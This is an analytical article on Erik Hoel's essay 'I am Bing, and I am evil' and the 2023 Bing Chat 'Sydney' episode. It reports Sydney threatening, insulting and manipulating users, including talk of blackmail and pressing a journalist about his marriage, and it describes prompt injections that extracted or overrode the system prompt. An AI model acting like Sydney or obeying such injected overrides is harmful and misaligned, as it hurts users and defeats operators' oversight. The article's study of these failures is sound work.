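# Erik Hoel's essay "I am Bing, and I am evil" and the Sydney episode

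## What Bing Chat did in February 2023 and how Microsoft responded

Erik Hoel, an American neuroscientist and writer, published the essay "I am Bing, and I am evil" in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, on 16 February 2023. It is about Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft had added to its Bing search engine nine days earlier. People testing the chatbot had begun to post screenshots of conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or declared its love for them. It often called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. Hoel took these outputs as proof that AI companies were releasing unsafe systems, and he urged the public to panic. How far the outputs support him depends a good deal on information that screenshots tend to omit, mainly what the user had typed beforehand and what Microsoft already knew.

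### How a chatbot of this kind works

Bing Chat ran on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. The model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. At every turn in a conversation, it continues the exchange so far, including its own earlier replies, so an odd early reply becomes part of the text on which later replies are based.

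The operator can steer the result with a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions in ordinary language that comes before every conversation and gives the chatbot its name, duties and limits. The operator can also change the model itself by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI, which had made ChatGPT and supplied Microsoft's model, favoured a kind of fine-tuning called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

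All this is usually meant to produce a stable persona, a consistent character that the model adopts in its answers, but the model can depart from it. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, asked Bing Chat to imagine an AI that was its opposite, and it produced a new character named Venom, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #1* (2023), a roundup of that week's events.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 with knowledge that stopped in 2021, whereas Bing Chat could search the web. *Bing: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first"* (Willison, 2023) describes how Bing Chat runs searches for the user and summarises the results. Those results go into the text that the model is continuing, so anything on the web about a user, or about Bing Chat itself, could end up in the conversation.

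### From the launch to Roose's transcript

On 7 February Microsoft (2023) opened Bing Chat to a limited preview with a waiting list and said it would extend the preview to millions of people in the coming weeks. It described the model only as a "next-generation" OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT. It also promised that Prometheus, its method for connecting the model to search, would bring "improved safety".

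The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got the chatbot to print its system prompt by telling it to ignore its previous instructions and write out the beginning of the document above. This is a prompt injection, a term that the programmer Simon Willison had coined the previous September, as Willison (2024) recalls in *Notes from Bing Chat*. The model receives the operator's instructions and the user's words as one text, so a user can write something that the model follows instead of the operator's instructions. The prompt addressed the model as Sydney and instructed it to identify itself as Bing Search and not to disclose the name Sydney. On 14 February Microsoft confirmed to the technology site The Verge that the prompt was genuine.

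Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, repeated Liu's trick on 9 February and posted the result on Twitter. Five days later he asked Bing Chat what it knew about him. According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023), the chatbot correctly listed publicly available personal details and then called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It added that it did not want to harm him or be harmed by him, and ended with a smiley. Von Hagen's tweet about the exchange, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 503*, quotes the harsher line "My rules are more important than not harming you". Bing Chat seems to have searched for his name and found his tweet of the leaked rules, so the model was then continuing a text in which the person asking had exposed it. Von Hagen told Time that he did not feel at risk, because the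 tool could do so little.

The quarrel over what year it was began when a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing nearby. Mowshowitz relates that the chatbot insisted the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and told the user, "You have not been a good user."

Other people set out to provoke the chatbot, or at least pressed it once it began to misbehave. When one user confronted it with an article about the prompt injection attacks, it called the article a hoax and, after more questions, called the person behind the attack an enemy. A journalist at The Verge got it to claim that it had watched Microsoft's developers through their webcams. There was no evidence for this, and Mowshowitz thought the conversation was "clearly primed". When an Associated Press reporter asked it to explain its complaints about news coverage, it compared the reporter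 to Hitler and accused them of involvement in a murder in the 1990s.

Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording in which the chatbot wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" and similar threats before the message disappeared. Time did not report what Lazar had typed beforehand, so its readers can't judge how hard he had pushed the chatbot. The disappearance suggests that Microsoft had a separate filter that checked the text only after it had reached the user's screen.

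Microsoft explained Bing's behaviour on 15 February in a post titled *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The company was fairly positive about the week overall and reported that 71 per cent of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. But it conceded that in sessions of fifteen or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected users' tone. This took "a lot of prompting", the company wrote, so most users would never see it.

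That describes some of the cases reasonably well, but not others. The quarrel over the year began with a request for cinema listings, and Bing seems to have threatened von Hagen in direct reply to a plain question he asked about himself. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that it was "disingenuous" of Microsoft to present the failures as just a matter of tone.

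The conversation that made Sydney famous fits Microsoft's description, at least for most of its length. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to Bing Chat for two hours and published the full transcript on 16 February, the day Hoel's essay appeared. Mowshowitz uses the transcript to follow what Roose typed at each stage.

Roose first asked about the name Sydney, the chatbot's rules and how it felt about them. He then introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the hidden part of a personality that holds its darkest wishes, and asked what Sydney's would be like. The chatbot answered, and when Roose asked which acts would satisfy those wishes, it listed several, including hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. The list then vanished, as Lazar's threat had, and a line about not knowing how to discuss the topic appeared in its place.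 Roose rephrased the question as a hypothetical and got a similar list, which was not deleted: wiping Bing's servers, setting up fake accounts to bully people, and manipulating users into illegal acts. He kept pressing until its answers included stolen nuclear codes and people killing each other, and that message vanished too. The chatbot then called him pushy and manipulative and asked to end the conversation.

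Roose continued the conversation with gentle questions, assured the chatbot that he was its friend, and asked it for a secret it had never told anyone. After some stalling, the chatbot said it was in love with him. Roose replied that he was married, but the chatbot answered that he was not happily married and kept insisting on this until he ended the conversation. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that Roose came away "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened".

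Roose's questions explain the list of destructive acts fairly well, since he had asked for one several times. They explain Bing's declaration of love less well, because he asked for a secret without suggesting what it should be, and Bing kept talking about love after he objected.

### The limits, and their loosening

Microsoft acted the next day. From 17 February, the date given in OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), users could have five turns in a conversation and fifty in a day, where a turn is one question plus one reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic with the earlier text cleared away. In its own announcement, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft repeated that very long sessions could confuse the model. It added that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations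 ran to fifty messages or more. (For a product on its way to millions of people, 1 per cent is still a lot of long conversations.)

Microsoft added a second restriction, which it did not mention in that announcement. Mollman (2023) reports in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, Bing Chat now replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Microsoft had also changed the system prompt to instruct the model to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience and to end the conversation when it disagreed with the user.

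The caps stopped most of the strange conversations but annoyed many testers, some of whom complained that Microsoft had lobotomised the chatbot. Within days, the company raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. Its announcement, *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, attributed the original caps to "a handful of cases" and said internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. Microsoft then added a switch between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones and said it had improved behaviours that had made replies "appear defensive or adversarial". The limits rose to 10 and 120 on 8 March, according to a tweet by Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi that Digital Trends reproduced, and to 20 and 200 by the end of the month, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). They eventually reached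 30 and 300.

Microsoft's response did not remove Sydney from the model. Cristiano Giardina, for example, brought the old persona back by building a web page with invisible text that overrode the system prompt when Bing Chat read it.

### What came out later about the release

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time. Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat had been running on it, so the public had first encountered GPT-4 as Sydney. Mehdi wrote in *Confirmed* that anyone who had used the preview in the previous six weeks had "already had an early look" at the model.

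By then, earlier hostile replies had also come to light. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta had complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named Sydney. As Mollman reports, Gupta wrote that the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When warned that Gupta might report it, it answered, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resembled the ones from February. Semafor found another forum user who wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely", and a customer service representative who plainly did not know what either user was talking about.

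Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, had tweeted that Sydney ran in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The company maintained that only an open preview could have revealed the problem, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott may well have been right about the lab, but Microsoft had already run a test outside it. That test had revealed the problem, and the people in charge of the product had not read the complaints.

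OpenAI warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, and Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The report is plausible, but the several other outlets that carried the story all relied on the Journal, whose sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter.

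The more serious allegation is that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up jointly to examine powerful new models before release. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the allegation to the New York Times in June 2024, adding that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4. In his account, which the NZ Herald republished, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

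Kokotajlo was passing on what others had told him, and Microsoft denied it at the time. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. He is contradicted by a later book extract by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which is based on insiders' recollections and summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Hagey writes that Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, failed to tell his board of directors.

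If Hagey is right, the replies in Gupta's complaint may have come from an early GPT-4, and Microsoft had about eleven weeks' warning of how the model it would launch could behave. If Shaw was right, they came from an older and different system, and the warning was much weaker.

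## The argument of the essay, step by step

Sydney prompted Hoel's essay, but he had wanted to restrict AI well before Bing Chat appeared. Hoel has a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he worked on consciousness. He has also written a novel, *The Revelations*, and essays for The Atlantic and the New York Times. On 30 June 2021 he published "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI". The title refers to Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humanity has revolted against thinking machines and outlawed them. Herbert's name for the revolt alludes to Samuel Butler, whose 1872 novel *Erewhon* describes a society that gave up its machines before they could overtake it.

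### The 2021 essay and what changed

Hoel's 2021 essay proposed in its subtitle to ban AI research "by treating it like human-animal hybrids". The comparison suggests that some things are wrong to create, even if good might come of them. Hoel distinguished weak AI, which does one kind of task, from strong AI, which would be general and perhaps conscious. In passages that readers of The Intrinsic Perspective quoted, he called strong AI "immoral in and of itself" and asked what anyone would do with it except keep it as a slave.

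His proposal was narrower than a ban on AI research. A company would have to show that its system was specialised, could not pass certain general tests and was not conscious in the way humans are. The science fiction writer Jetse de Vries quoted this passage in a reply that July, *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"* (2021), and objected that the only way to learn whether a system can pass a forbidden test is to build it and test it. If it passes, the company has already made what the rule forbids, and de Vries asked whether it should then "euthanise" the system. He added that nobody had a reliable test for consciousness. He also thought the benefits of AI were too large to give up, and estimated that self-driving cars alone could save 135,000 lives a year.

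By 2023 Hoel was worried mainly about what AI might do to people, and whether it was conscious had become a side issue. In 2021 he did not count GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, as strong AI, though he thought such systems might be getting close. In February 2023 he wrote that AGI "is here". He also no longer proposed a rule for companies to follow, and instead wanted public pressure first and the details later.

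Hoel explained part of this shift about a week after the Bing essay, in a follow-up titled *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person* (2023). In 2017 he had argued against superintelligence using the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly the result that no single learning method does best at every possible task. He took this to mean that specialised systems would advance far faster than general ones. In the follow-up he wrote "I was wrong", because companies had since trained models simply to predict text and the models had turned out to be useful for a huge range of tasks.

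### The argument of February 2023

Without its jokes and asides, the argument of *I am Bing, and I am evil* runs roughly like this:

1. Nuclear weapons and climate change threaten the whole species, and collective action has reduced both threats.
2. AGI, an AI that can reason across most tasks about as well as a person, has arrived in a rough form.
3. Sydney shows that the companies building AGI will release systems that are not safe.
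4. A species that creates an intelligent rival puts itself in danger, as the fate of the Neanderthals shows.
5. People act together against a threat of this size only once it frightens them.
6. So the public and governments, rather than companies, should decide whether such rivals come into existence, and more people need to panic for that to happen.

Hoel's claim about Sydney is more modest than the essay's title suggests. He wrote that he did not think Sydney could be a global threat "today", because it lacked the "coherence and intelligence" to be one. His subtitle says that Microsoft's AI "really does herald a global threat", which places the threat in the future. He used Sydney mainly as evidence about Microsoft. He expected that a company willing to release this system for a slightly better search engine would also release a much more capable one with the same kind of fault.

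Hoel agrees that Sydney could not carry out its threats, so pointing this out is not enough to rebut his argument. A critic would have to show that companies take more care when more is at stake, or that more capable models no longer have the fault. The complaints from India that Microsoft overlooked in 2022 support Hoel on the first point, although he doesn't mention them.

The claim that AGI had arrived is much weaker. Hoel wrote that its arrival was no longer "a matter of debate", though he called it an "extremely beta form" of AGI. His evidence was that language models beat the average person on reasoning tests and passed graduate exams. In the follow-up, he called ChatGPT arguably more general in its intelligence than any living person, but granted that it made things up and got specifics wrong. On the definition above, such a system has very broad knowledge but still doesn't reason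 as well as a person at many tasks.

He may not have needed the claim. Two readers who largely agreed with the essay, one of them a former federal regulator, doubted that language models would ever become AGI. The regulator still wanted better controls on them. The other thought the real problem was that companies put profit and publicity ahead of social welfare, which would matter whenever AGI came. Hoel wrote in the follow-up that AI might not surpass humans for decades, or even a century. That doesn't affect his complaint about the companies, but it weakens his case that everyone had to panic in February 2023.

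### What the bomb and the climate can show

Hoel's case for collective action begins with a story about Kyoto. The American committee choosing targets for the atom bomb had put the city first on its list, but Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued that its destruction would be a loss to the whole world, and President Truman sided with him. Hoel offers this as an early case of thinking about the species rather than the nation. But the bomb fell on Nagasaki instead. The story is also an odd precedent for an essay in praise of public panic, because Stimson prevailed in secret, through his office.

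The rest of the nuclear record is better evidence. Only two nuclear weapons have been used in war, and Hoel counts only nine countries that have them. He had made a similar case in the comments on his 2021 essay, after a reader who grew up in the Cold War told him that all the emotional talk about the bomb had accomplished very little. Hoel replied that disarmament had cut warheads from 30,000 to around 1,700 viable ones. (Those figures fit the American arsenal and its deployed warheads, not the world's.) He also cited the ban on biological weapons and wrote that no major state had an active biological weapons programme. That precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran a large programme for years.

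A record like this is also hard to learn from. If a full nuclear war had broken out in 1962, hardly anyone would be left to write about how badly humanity had handled the bomb. People who look back on a threat to humanity will always find that humanity survived it, whether through good management or luck.

Hoel gives two climate forecasts for 2100. He attributes a range of 3 to 5 degrees of warming to the UN and takes a likely figure of about 3 degrees from a 2020 article in Nature. The two don't fit together very well, because the likely figure is at the very bottom of the UN range. He also says the lower figure holds only if political will lasts. So one of his two examples of success is a prediction about the end of the century. Another reader objected that even extreme warming would not destroy the species and that the word "existential" should be kept for things that would. If that reader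 was right, the bomb is Hoel's only example of people holding off an existential threat.

Hoel gives humanity "solid Ds" on both problems and argues that any passing grade is enough. That is fair if AI is the same sort of danger, but his argument is weaker when he turns to the worst cases.

Many of the people most afraid of AI worry about recursive self-improvement. An AI that could rewrite its own code would become more intelligent, which would make it better at rewriting its code, and so on until nobody could control it. Hoel doesn't ask readers to believe this scenario, which he says looks "eerily similar" to two older fears of feedback loops. One was that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, and the other was that melting permafrost would turn the Earth into Venus. The atmosphere did not burn and the Earth is not turning into Venus, but nuclear weapons and global warming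 were still dangerous. Hoel concludes that AI is an existential risk even if the people who fear recursive self-improvement are wrong about it.

I think the history supports only part of this.

 It shows that a technology can be dangerous even when the first doomsday story about it is false. It doesn't show that AI is such a technology. If you take away the burning atmosphere, you still have Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and if you take away Venus, you still have a warming planet. If you take the feedback loop away from AI as it stood in February 2023, you have a chatbot that Hoel himself considered too incoherent to threaten the world, plus a guess about its successors. A sceptic could even turn the history around, since people had twice feared a runaway process that never came. (Two cases are too few to settle it either way.)

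The best reply came from a reader in the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective, who wrote that humanity managed to contain nuclear weapons only because the atmosphere did not catch fire. If it had, no later treaty would have mattered. Similarly, the reader thought, humanity can muddle through with AI only if AI does not very quickly become a rogue superintelligence.

This reader did not want people to sit back, but the reply seriously weakens Hoel's claim that in the end "the specifics didn't matter". Whether a D is a passing grade depends on how fast the danger grows. Governments can respond late to a slow danger, make mistakes and correct them, as they have with emissions, but they may get no second attempt with a fast one. Hoel's history of muddling through is therefore evidence about slow dangers, for which panic is least urgent.

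Hoel seems to have become concerned about the loop in which AI systems build smarter ones. On 15 September 2026 he published a post called "Humanity's Flight 93 Moment", whose subtitle calls for a ban on "smart machines making smarter machines".

### The Neanderthals

Hoel uses human evolution to explain why AI would be dangerous even without a feedback loop. He writes that nine human species existed 300,000 years ago and that only ours is left. "We almost certainly killed them," he says of the others, and he dismisses doubts about this as "academic quibbling". He compares companies that build AI to Neanderthals who welcome *Homo sapiens* into their camp and look forward to the advances in hunting.

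Hoel is far too confident that our ancestors killed the Neanderthals, given what he concedes in the same paragraph. He allows that there may have been no war, and that our ancestors may have just hunted better and filled the Neanderthals' niche. He attributes the idea of a 100,000-year territorial war to a minority of scientists. He also mentions interbreeding, which complicates the story, since many people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA.

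But Hoel's argument doesn't depend on whether *Homo sapiens* murdered the Neanderthals or outcompeted them. "Either way, they're dead," he writes. A more serious difficulty is that the two species needed the same food and land, and both were shaped by natural selection, which favoured those who survived and bred. Bing Chat needed neither food nor land, and between conversations it existed only as a file on Microsoft's servers. Hoel stresses that AI shares none of our DNA, which he thinks makes it more dangerous than a human cousin, but this could equally mean that AI has none of the drives that made the two species compete.

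The essay doesn't really answer this, but Hoel did in the follow-up. He borrowed the idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals give an intelligent agent some of the same intermediate aims. Suppose someone tells a superintelligent system to maximise the output of a paperclip factory. A new instruction could stop it from reaching that goal, so the system has a reason to prevent its owner from giving one, and in Hoel's version its first incentive is to escape. It would then compete with people for control without having evolved to do so. This argument is much better than the one about Neanderthals. But it assumes a system that pursues a goal consistently over time, and Hoel said Sydney lacked that consistency.

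### The Altman quotation

Hoel also argued that the people building AI were afraid of it. He wrote that the "breakneck progress" had left them "no longer sanguine" about the future of humanity. His example was OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

Altman did make the remark, but in 2015, when he was running the startup funder Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist, so the remark isn't evidence that recent progress had changed his mind. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm says we're in a 'mega-bubble'* reported it from an on-stage interview at a conference held by Airbnb. TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* has a longer version, in which AI will "probably, most likely, sort of" lead to the end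 of the world, which sounds more flippant.

Altman was at least partly serious. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, noted that in the same interview Altman said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety if he were President Obama, and that he had recently invested in a company working on the problem. That year Altman also wrote two blog posts about machine intelligence, the first on why people should fear it. A later linkpost, *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, reproduces them in full.

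The correct date therefore undermines Hoel's point that Altman lost his optimism as the models improved. It doesn't affect Hoel's other point, that Altman described the danger in public and then helped found a company to build the technology. Hoel asks about this in a footnote and guesses that Altman was betting on enormous benefits, much as Sam Bankman-Fried had gambled at the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That comparison works only if Altman meant the joke as an actual estimate, and nothing in the interview suggests that he did.

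Hoel used the line without a date, as did Mowshowitz in his roundup that week. The quotation still circulates without its context, as Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* points out.

### Where the title comes from

When a user asked Sydney which video game character it related to most, it chose the evil AI from *Portal*, a puzzle game in which a murderous computer runs the player through a series of tests. Hoel then remarks that Sydney "can play the part really well" and gives as an example the line "I am Bing, and I am evil", which looks like a confession when used as the essay's title. So by his own account the chatbot was playing a villain, or at least talking like one after the subject had come up. This is roughly what one would expect from a language model continuing a conversation about an evil computer.

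The original post behind the line hasn't been found, and Hoel doesn't report what the user typed just before it. He admits in a footnote that some of his examples might be hoaxes and that he had "no way to verify them independently". Most of the screenshots came from the Bing forum on Reddit. He thought Microsoft was probably updating the model so often that other people might not get the same answers. He argued that there were enough examples to justify the essay even if one or two were fake, and that outlets such as Vice and Forbes had treated the examples as real.

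The defence works for the examples taken together, since Microsoft had conceded by then that long sessions could go wrong, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, was confident that the strange screenshots were real. It is weaker for the title, which relies on a single line. Even if that line is authentic, it is poor evidence of malice, and Hoel had better examples, such as the threat to von Hagen.

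### Reposts and the follow-up

The essay spread partly through excerpts. On 17 February 2023 RealClearBooks, a site that links to writing elsewhere, ran the paragraph in which Hoel introduces AGI as the third threat to humanity, under the headline *Microsoft's New AI Heralds a Global Threat*. A blog called The Daily Eudemon reposted the opening, from the atom bomb to the exam results. Neither passage contains Hoel's examples of Sydney's behaviour or his concession that Sydney was not a global threat, so anyone who did not click through read his warning without them. On 3 April Hoel made his case to the economist Russ Roberts in a nearly 90-minute interview, EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023).

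By then he had published the follow-up, which RealClearBooks excerpted on 1 March. It is calmer and consists mostly of objections with his replies. For instance, Hoel answers the objection that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" by arguing that you can't infer what a system can do from the task it was trained on. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and they ended up with abilities that have little to do with reproduction. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks predicting text must be harmless, though it gives no reason to think predicting text is dangerous.

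Hoel is less convincing on his own analogies. When a co-founder of OpenAI compared fear of AI to the old fear of electricity, Hoel objected that AI was unlike any earlier technology: "There is no analogy." Yet in the same piece he writes that civilisation will have to reckon with AI "in exactly the same way" as with climate change and nuclear weapons. These views are just about compatible if a new kind of technology can raise familiar political problems. But the less AI resembles earlier technologies, the less anyone can infer from the politics of climate change and nuclear weapons.

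The biggest change is in what Hoel asks for. In the first essay he had told his readers, "you don't need a plan. You just need to panic." Now he wrote that there was "a clear plan", which was to slow down AGI research at the big technology companies through social, legal and governmental pressure. He suggested making companies liable for what their AIs write, and proposed that a rich donor such as Elon Musk pay for a lawsuit to take the question to the US Supreme Court. He had some encouragement from Justice Neil Gorsuch, who had suggested in a recent hearing that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, would not protect AI-generated text.

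Hoel preferred this to relying on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He wrote that such research had "amounted to essentially nothing" so far. RLHF seems to contradict this claim, since safety researchers had helped to develop it and OpenAI had used it to make ChatGPT much better behaved than Sydney.

He also denied that his call for activism was a call for violence, and a footnote to the first essay supports him, since it said that violence never helps a movement. To people who doubted that activism could work at all, he replied that it "already has", citing a statement about AI safety that OpenAI had released on the Thursday of the previous week. He was sure this was no coincidence. But that Thursday was 16 February, the day his own essay came out, so OpenAI can hardly have been responding to the campaign he called for in it. It may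 have been responding to a week of embarrassing screenshots.

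## Whether Sydney's words showed a real danger

Hoel argued that a stronger model with Sydney's fault would be dangerous. In The Intrinsic Perspective, he compared the chatbot to Loab, a disturbing woman who had appeared in an image generator's pictures the year before. He wrote that Sydney too had "hellish state-spaces hidden deep within its personality core", meaning patterns of behaviour that nobody had noticed. He feared that an unlucky prompt might lead a future AGI to fall into such a pattern and make the world a hell.

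The Sydney episode is decent evidence that a company can release a chatbot without knowing how it will behave. It is much less clear whether a chatbot that writes threats would carry them out if it could.

### Loab

Steph Maj Swanson, an artist in Sweden, reported finding Loab in April 2022 while experimenting with negative prompts, in which the user asks an image generator for a picture as unlike the given words as possible. Swanson asked for the opposite of the actor Marlon Brando and got a logo of a skyline with the lettering "DIGITA PNTICS". They then asked for the opposite of the logo and got several pictures of the same devastated-looking older woman with red patches on her cheeks. Swanson named her Loab after the lettering in one of the pictures. When Swanson used the pictures as prompts, the results became violent and gory, and Loab kept reappearing even after Swanson mixed in other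 images.

An image generator represents pictures as points in a mathematical space, with similar pictures close together. Swanson guessed that Loab's region of this space was near gory pictures and far from almost everything else. That may well be right, but Swanson declined to name the software, so outsiders could hardly check it, and some suspected that Loab was an internet horror story.

Even if the Loab story is taken at face value, it is a poor match for Sydney. Swanson found Loab by asking twice for the opposite of something, which hardly any users would do, whereas Bing Chat became hostile with someone who wanted cinema times. That difference reflects worse on Microsoft, because ordinary testing could have revealed the problem, and in India apparently did. But because users found the fault within days, it is a weak example of a state hidden deep inside a model.

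### Whether a threat is evidence of a plan

That week Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected many of the worst screenshots on the forum LessWrong under the title *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, replied that calling them misalignment was probably a mistake. Language models make things up, and Wentworth thought they could make up a threat just as they could a citation. If a model writes that it is thinking about ways to kill someone, that doesn't mean any computation inside it is about killing that person. Wentworth thought real misalignment would be output that causes harm, or that the model has optimised to cause harm, such as a message that drives a reader to suicide.

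Some readers thought this went too far. People who are not trying to kill you very rarely say that they are, so surely a threat is strong evidence? The reply was that one has to compare the would-be killer with the likeliest alternative, such as an actor playing a villain. In terms of probability, a threat should raise the odds of a real plan by the factor

P(threat | plan) / P(threat | no plan).

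A threat from an ordinary person is strong evidence of danger, because harmless people rarely make threats. It is almost no evidence when it comes from an actor playing a villain, who would be likely to say it whether or not he was dangerous. A language model has learned from text full of quarrels and villains, so the actor is the better comparison.

But an actor stops when the scene ends, while a language model continues from whatever it has already written. One reader imagined a future model with free access to the internet that writes "I'm thinking about ways to kill you", and wondered what web requests would follow that sentence. Another mentioned SayCan, a robot system in which a language model writes a plan and other software turns the steps into movements. In such a system, a model that played a murderer convincingly could get someone killed. This is a good reason not to dismiss such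 outputs in general, though Bing Chat could do little except search and write.

A reader also proposed a test. The user would tell Bing Chat that they had a rare condition and would kill themselves if they read the name of a certain actor, and would then provoke it by talking about prompt injection. If the chatbot's hostility amounted to an intention to harm, it could easily act on it by writing the name. Another reader tried roughly this in about five conversations. In most of them Bing Chat got annoyed, sometimes angry, and ended the conversation, but it never wrote the name. This result favours Wentworth's view, but five conversations are very few, and Microsoft seems to have given the chatbot the ability to end conversations that same day, which gave it another way to respond.

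Hubinger had used "misalignment" differently, to mean that the chatbot did not behave as Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. Wentworth accepted that Bing Chat was misaligned in this sense, but thought invented sources would be far more common than threats and could cost Microsoft more if somebody relied on one and sued. Hubinger answered that ChatGPT also invented sources, but was very hard to get to threaten anyone. Hubinger's definition is enough to support Hoel's complaint about careless companies, but Hoel's prediction about a murderous AGI requires something closer to Wentworth's.

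The essayist Rohit Krishnan made a similar objection in the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective. He thought Bing Chat produced drama because it had learned from human conversation, which often ends in drama. He wrote that this did not imply intention or agency, and that he looked forward to chatbots with personalities as useful assistants. Another commenter added that writing about AI is full of deranged machines, so a model that predicts how an AI would answer will sometimes produce one. That explains Sydney only in part, because few science fiction computers argue about what year it is or beg a journalist to leave his wife. Those replies look more like bad arguments between people online.

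In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, answered "yes and no" to whether Bing Chat's behavior showed the first signs of the dangers he had described. His best guess was that Bing Chat was acting out a kind of story it had seen before and had not developed goals of its own. He added that acting out a story could be dangerous too, a point missing from Krishnan's objection.

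### Gwern's explanation

None of this explains why Bing Chat was so much worse than ChatGPT. Gwern Branwen, the pseudonymous writer who had vouched for the screenshots, offered the most detailed guess in a comment on Hubinger's post. Willison wrote in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* that Branwen's guess fitted some of his own suspicions.

Microsoft had called Sydney's model more powerful than ChatGPT but refused to name it, so Gwern guessed that it was an early version of GPT-4. He also guessed that OpenAI had not shared its human ratings for RLHF with Microsoft, because the two companies were rivals as well as partners. ChatGPT, whose success was unexpected, had come out only two and a half months earlier, so Microsoft could hardly have built its own RLHF system in that time. But it could have fine-tuned the model on sample conversations, which is quick and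 easy.

Fine-tuning on conversations teaches a model to imitate them, so in a quarrel its next reply may well be another insult. Under RLHF, raters would mark down an insult whatever came before it. This difference would explain why ChatGPT tended to return to normal after an odd reply, while Bing Chat got steadily worse.

A simple calculation shows why length would matter. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each turn and never recovers. The chance that it has gone wrong by turn *n* is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent after five turns, 14 per cent after fifteen and 39 per cent after fifty. (The true risk per turn would depend on the user, and someone who asks about a shadow self for an hour presumably raises it.)

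The last part of Gwern's explanation is that Bing Chat could search the web. Each article about Sydney's bad temper gave it something new to find when a user asked about Sydney, and made another bad-tempered reply more likely. Gwern expected the same articles to end up in the training data of later models, so that Microsoft could never get rid of the character completely.

Gwern was right that the model was GPT-4. He later wrote that Microsoft's announcement had confirmed his whole theory, but it confirmed only which model was used. His claim that the model lacked RLHF is still an inference. OpenAI reportedly warned that the model needed more training, which fits his theory, but did not say which kind. He also relied on a launch presentation by Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI for new models. She described fine-tuning and a simulator in which the model played a hostile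 user, but she did not describe RLHF. That is weak evidence, because people leave a lot out of launch presentations.

The complaints from India fit the theory poorly. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive, tweeted that the first Sydney had run on Turing-Megatron, an older language model. If Deepa Gupta was talking to that model in November 2022, two quite different models produced much the same insults. The cause would then more likely be something they shared, such as Microsoft's instructions or its sample conversations. Gwern himself suspected that old chatbot data, full of small talk and emoji, had given Sydney its manner. A later comment in *Impressions from base GPT-4* attributes Sydney's stubbornness to GPT-4 as it was before fine-tuning. On this view, the model was so good at guessing what sort of person was writing that it settled on a guess too early and kept to it.

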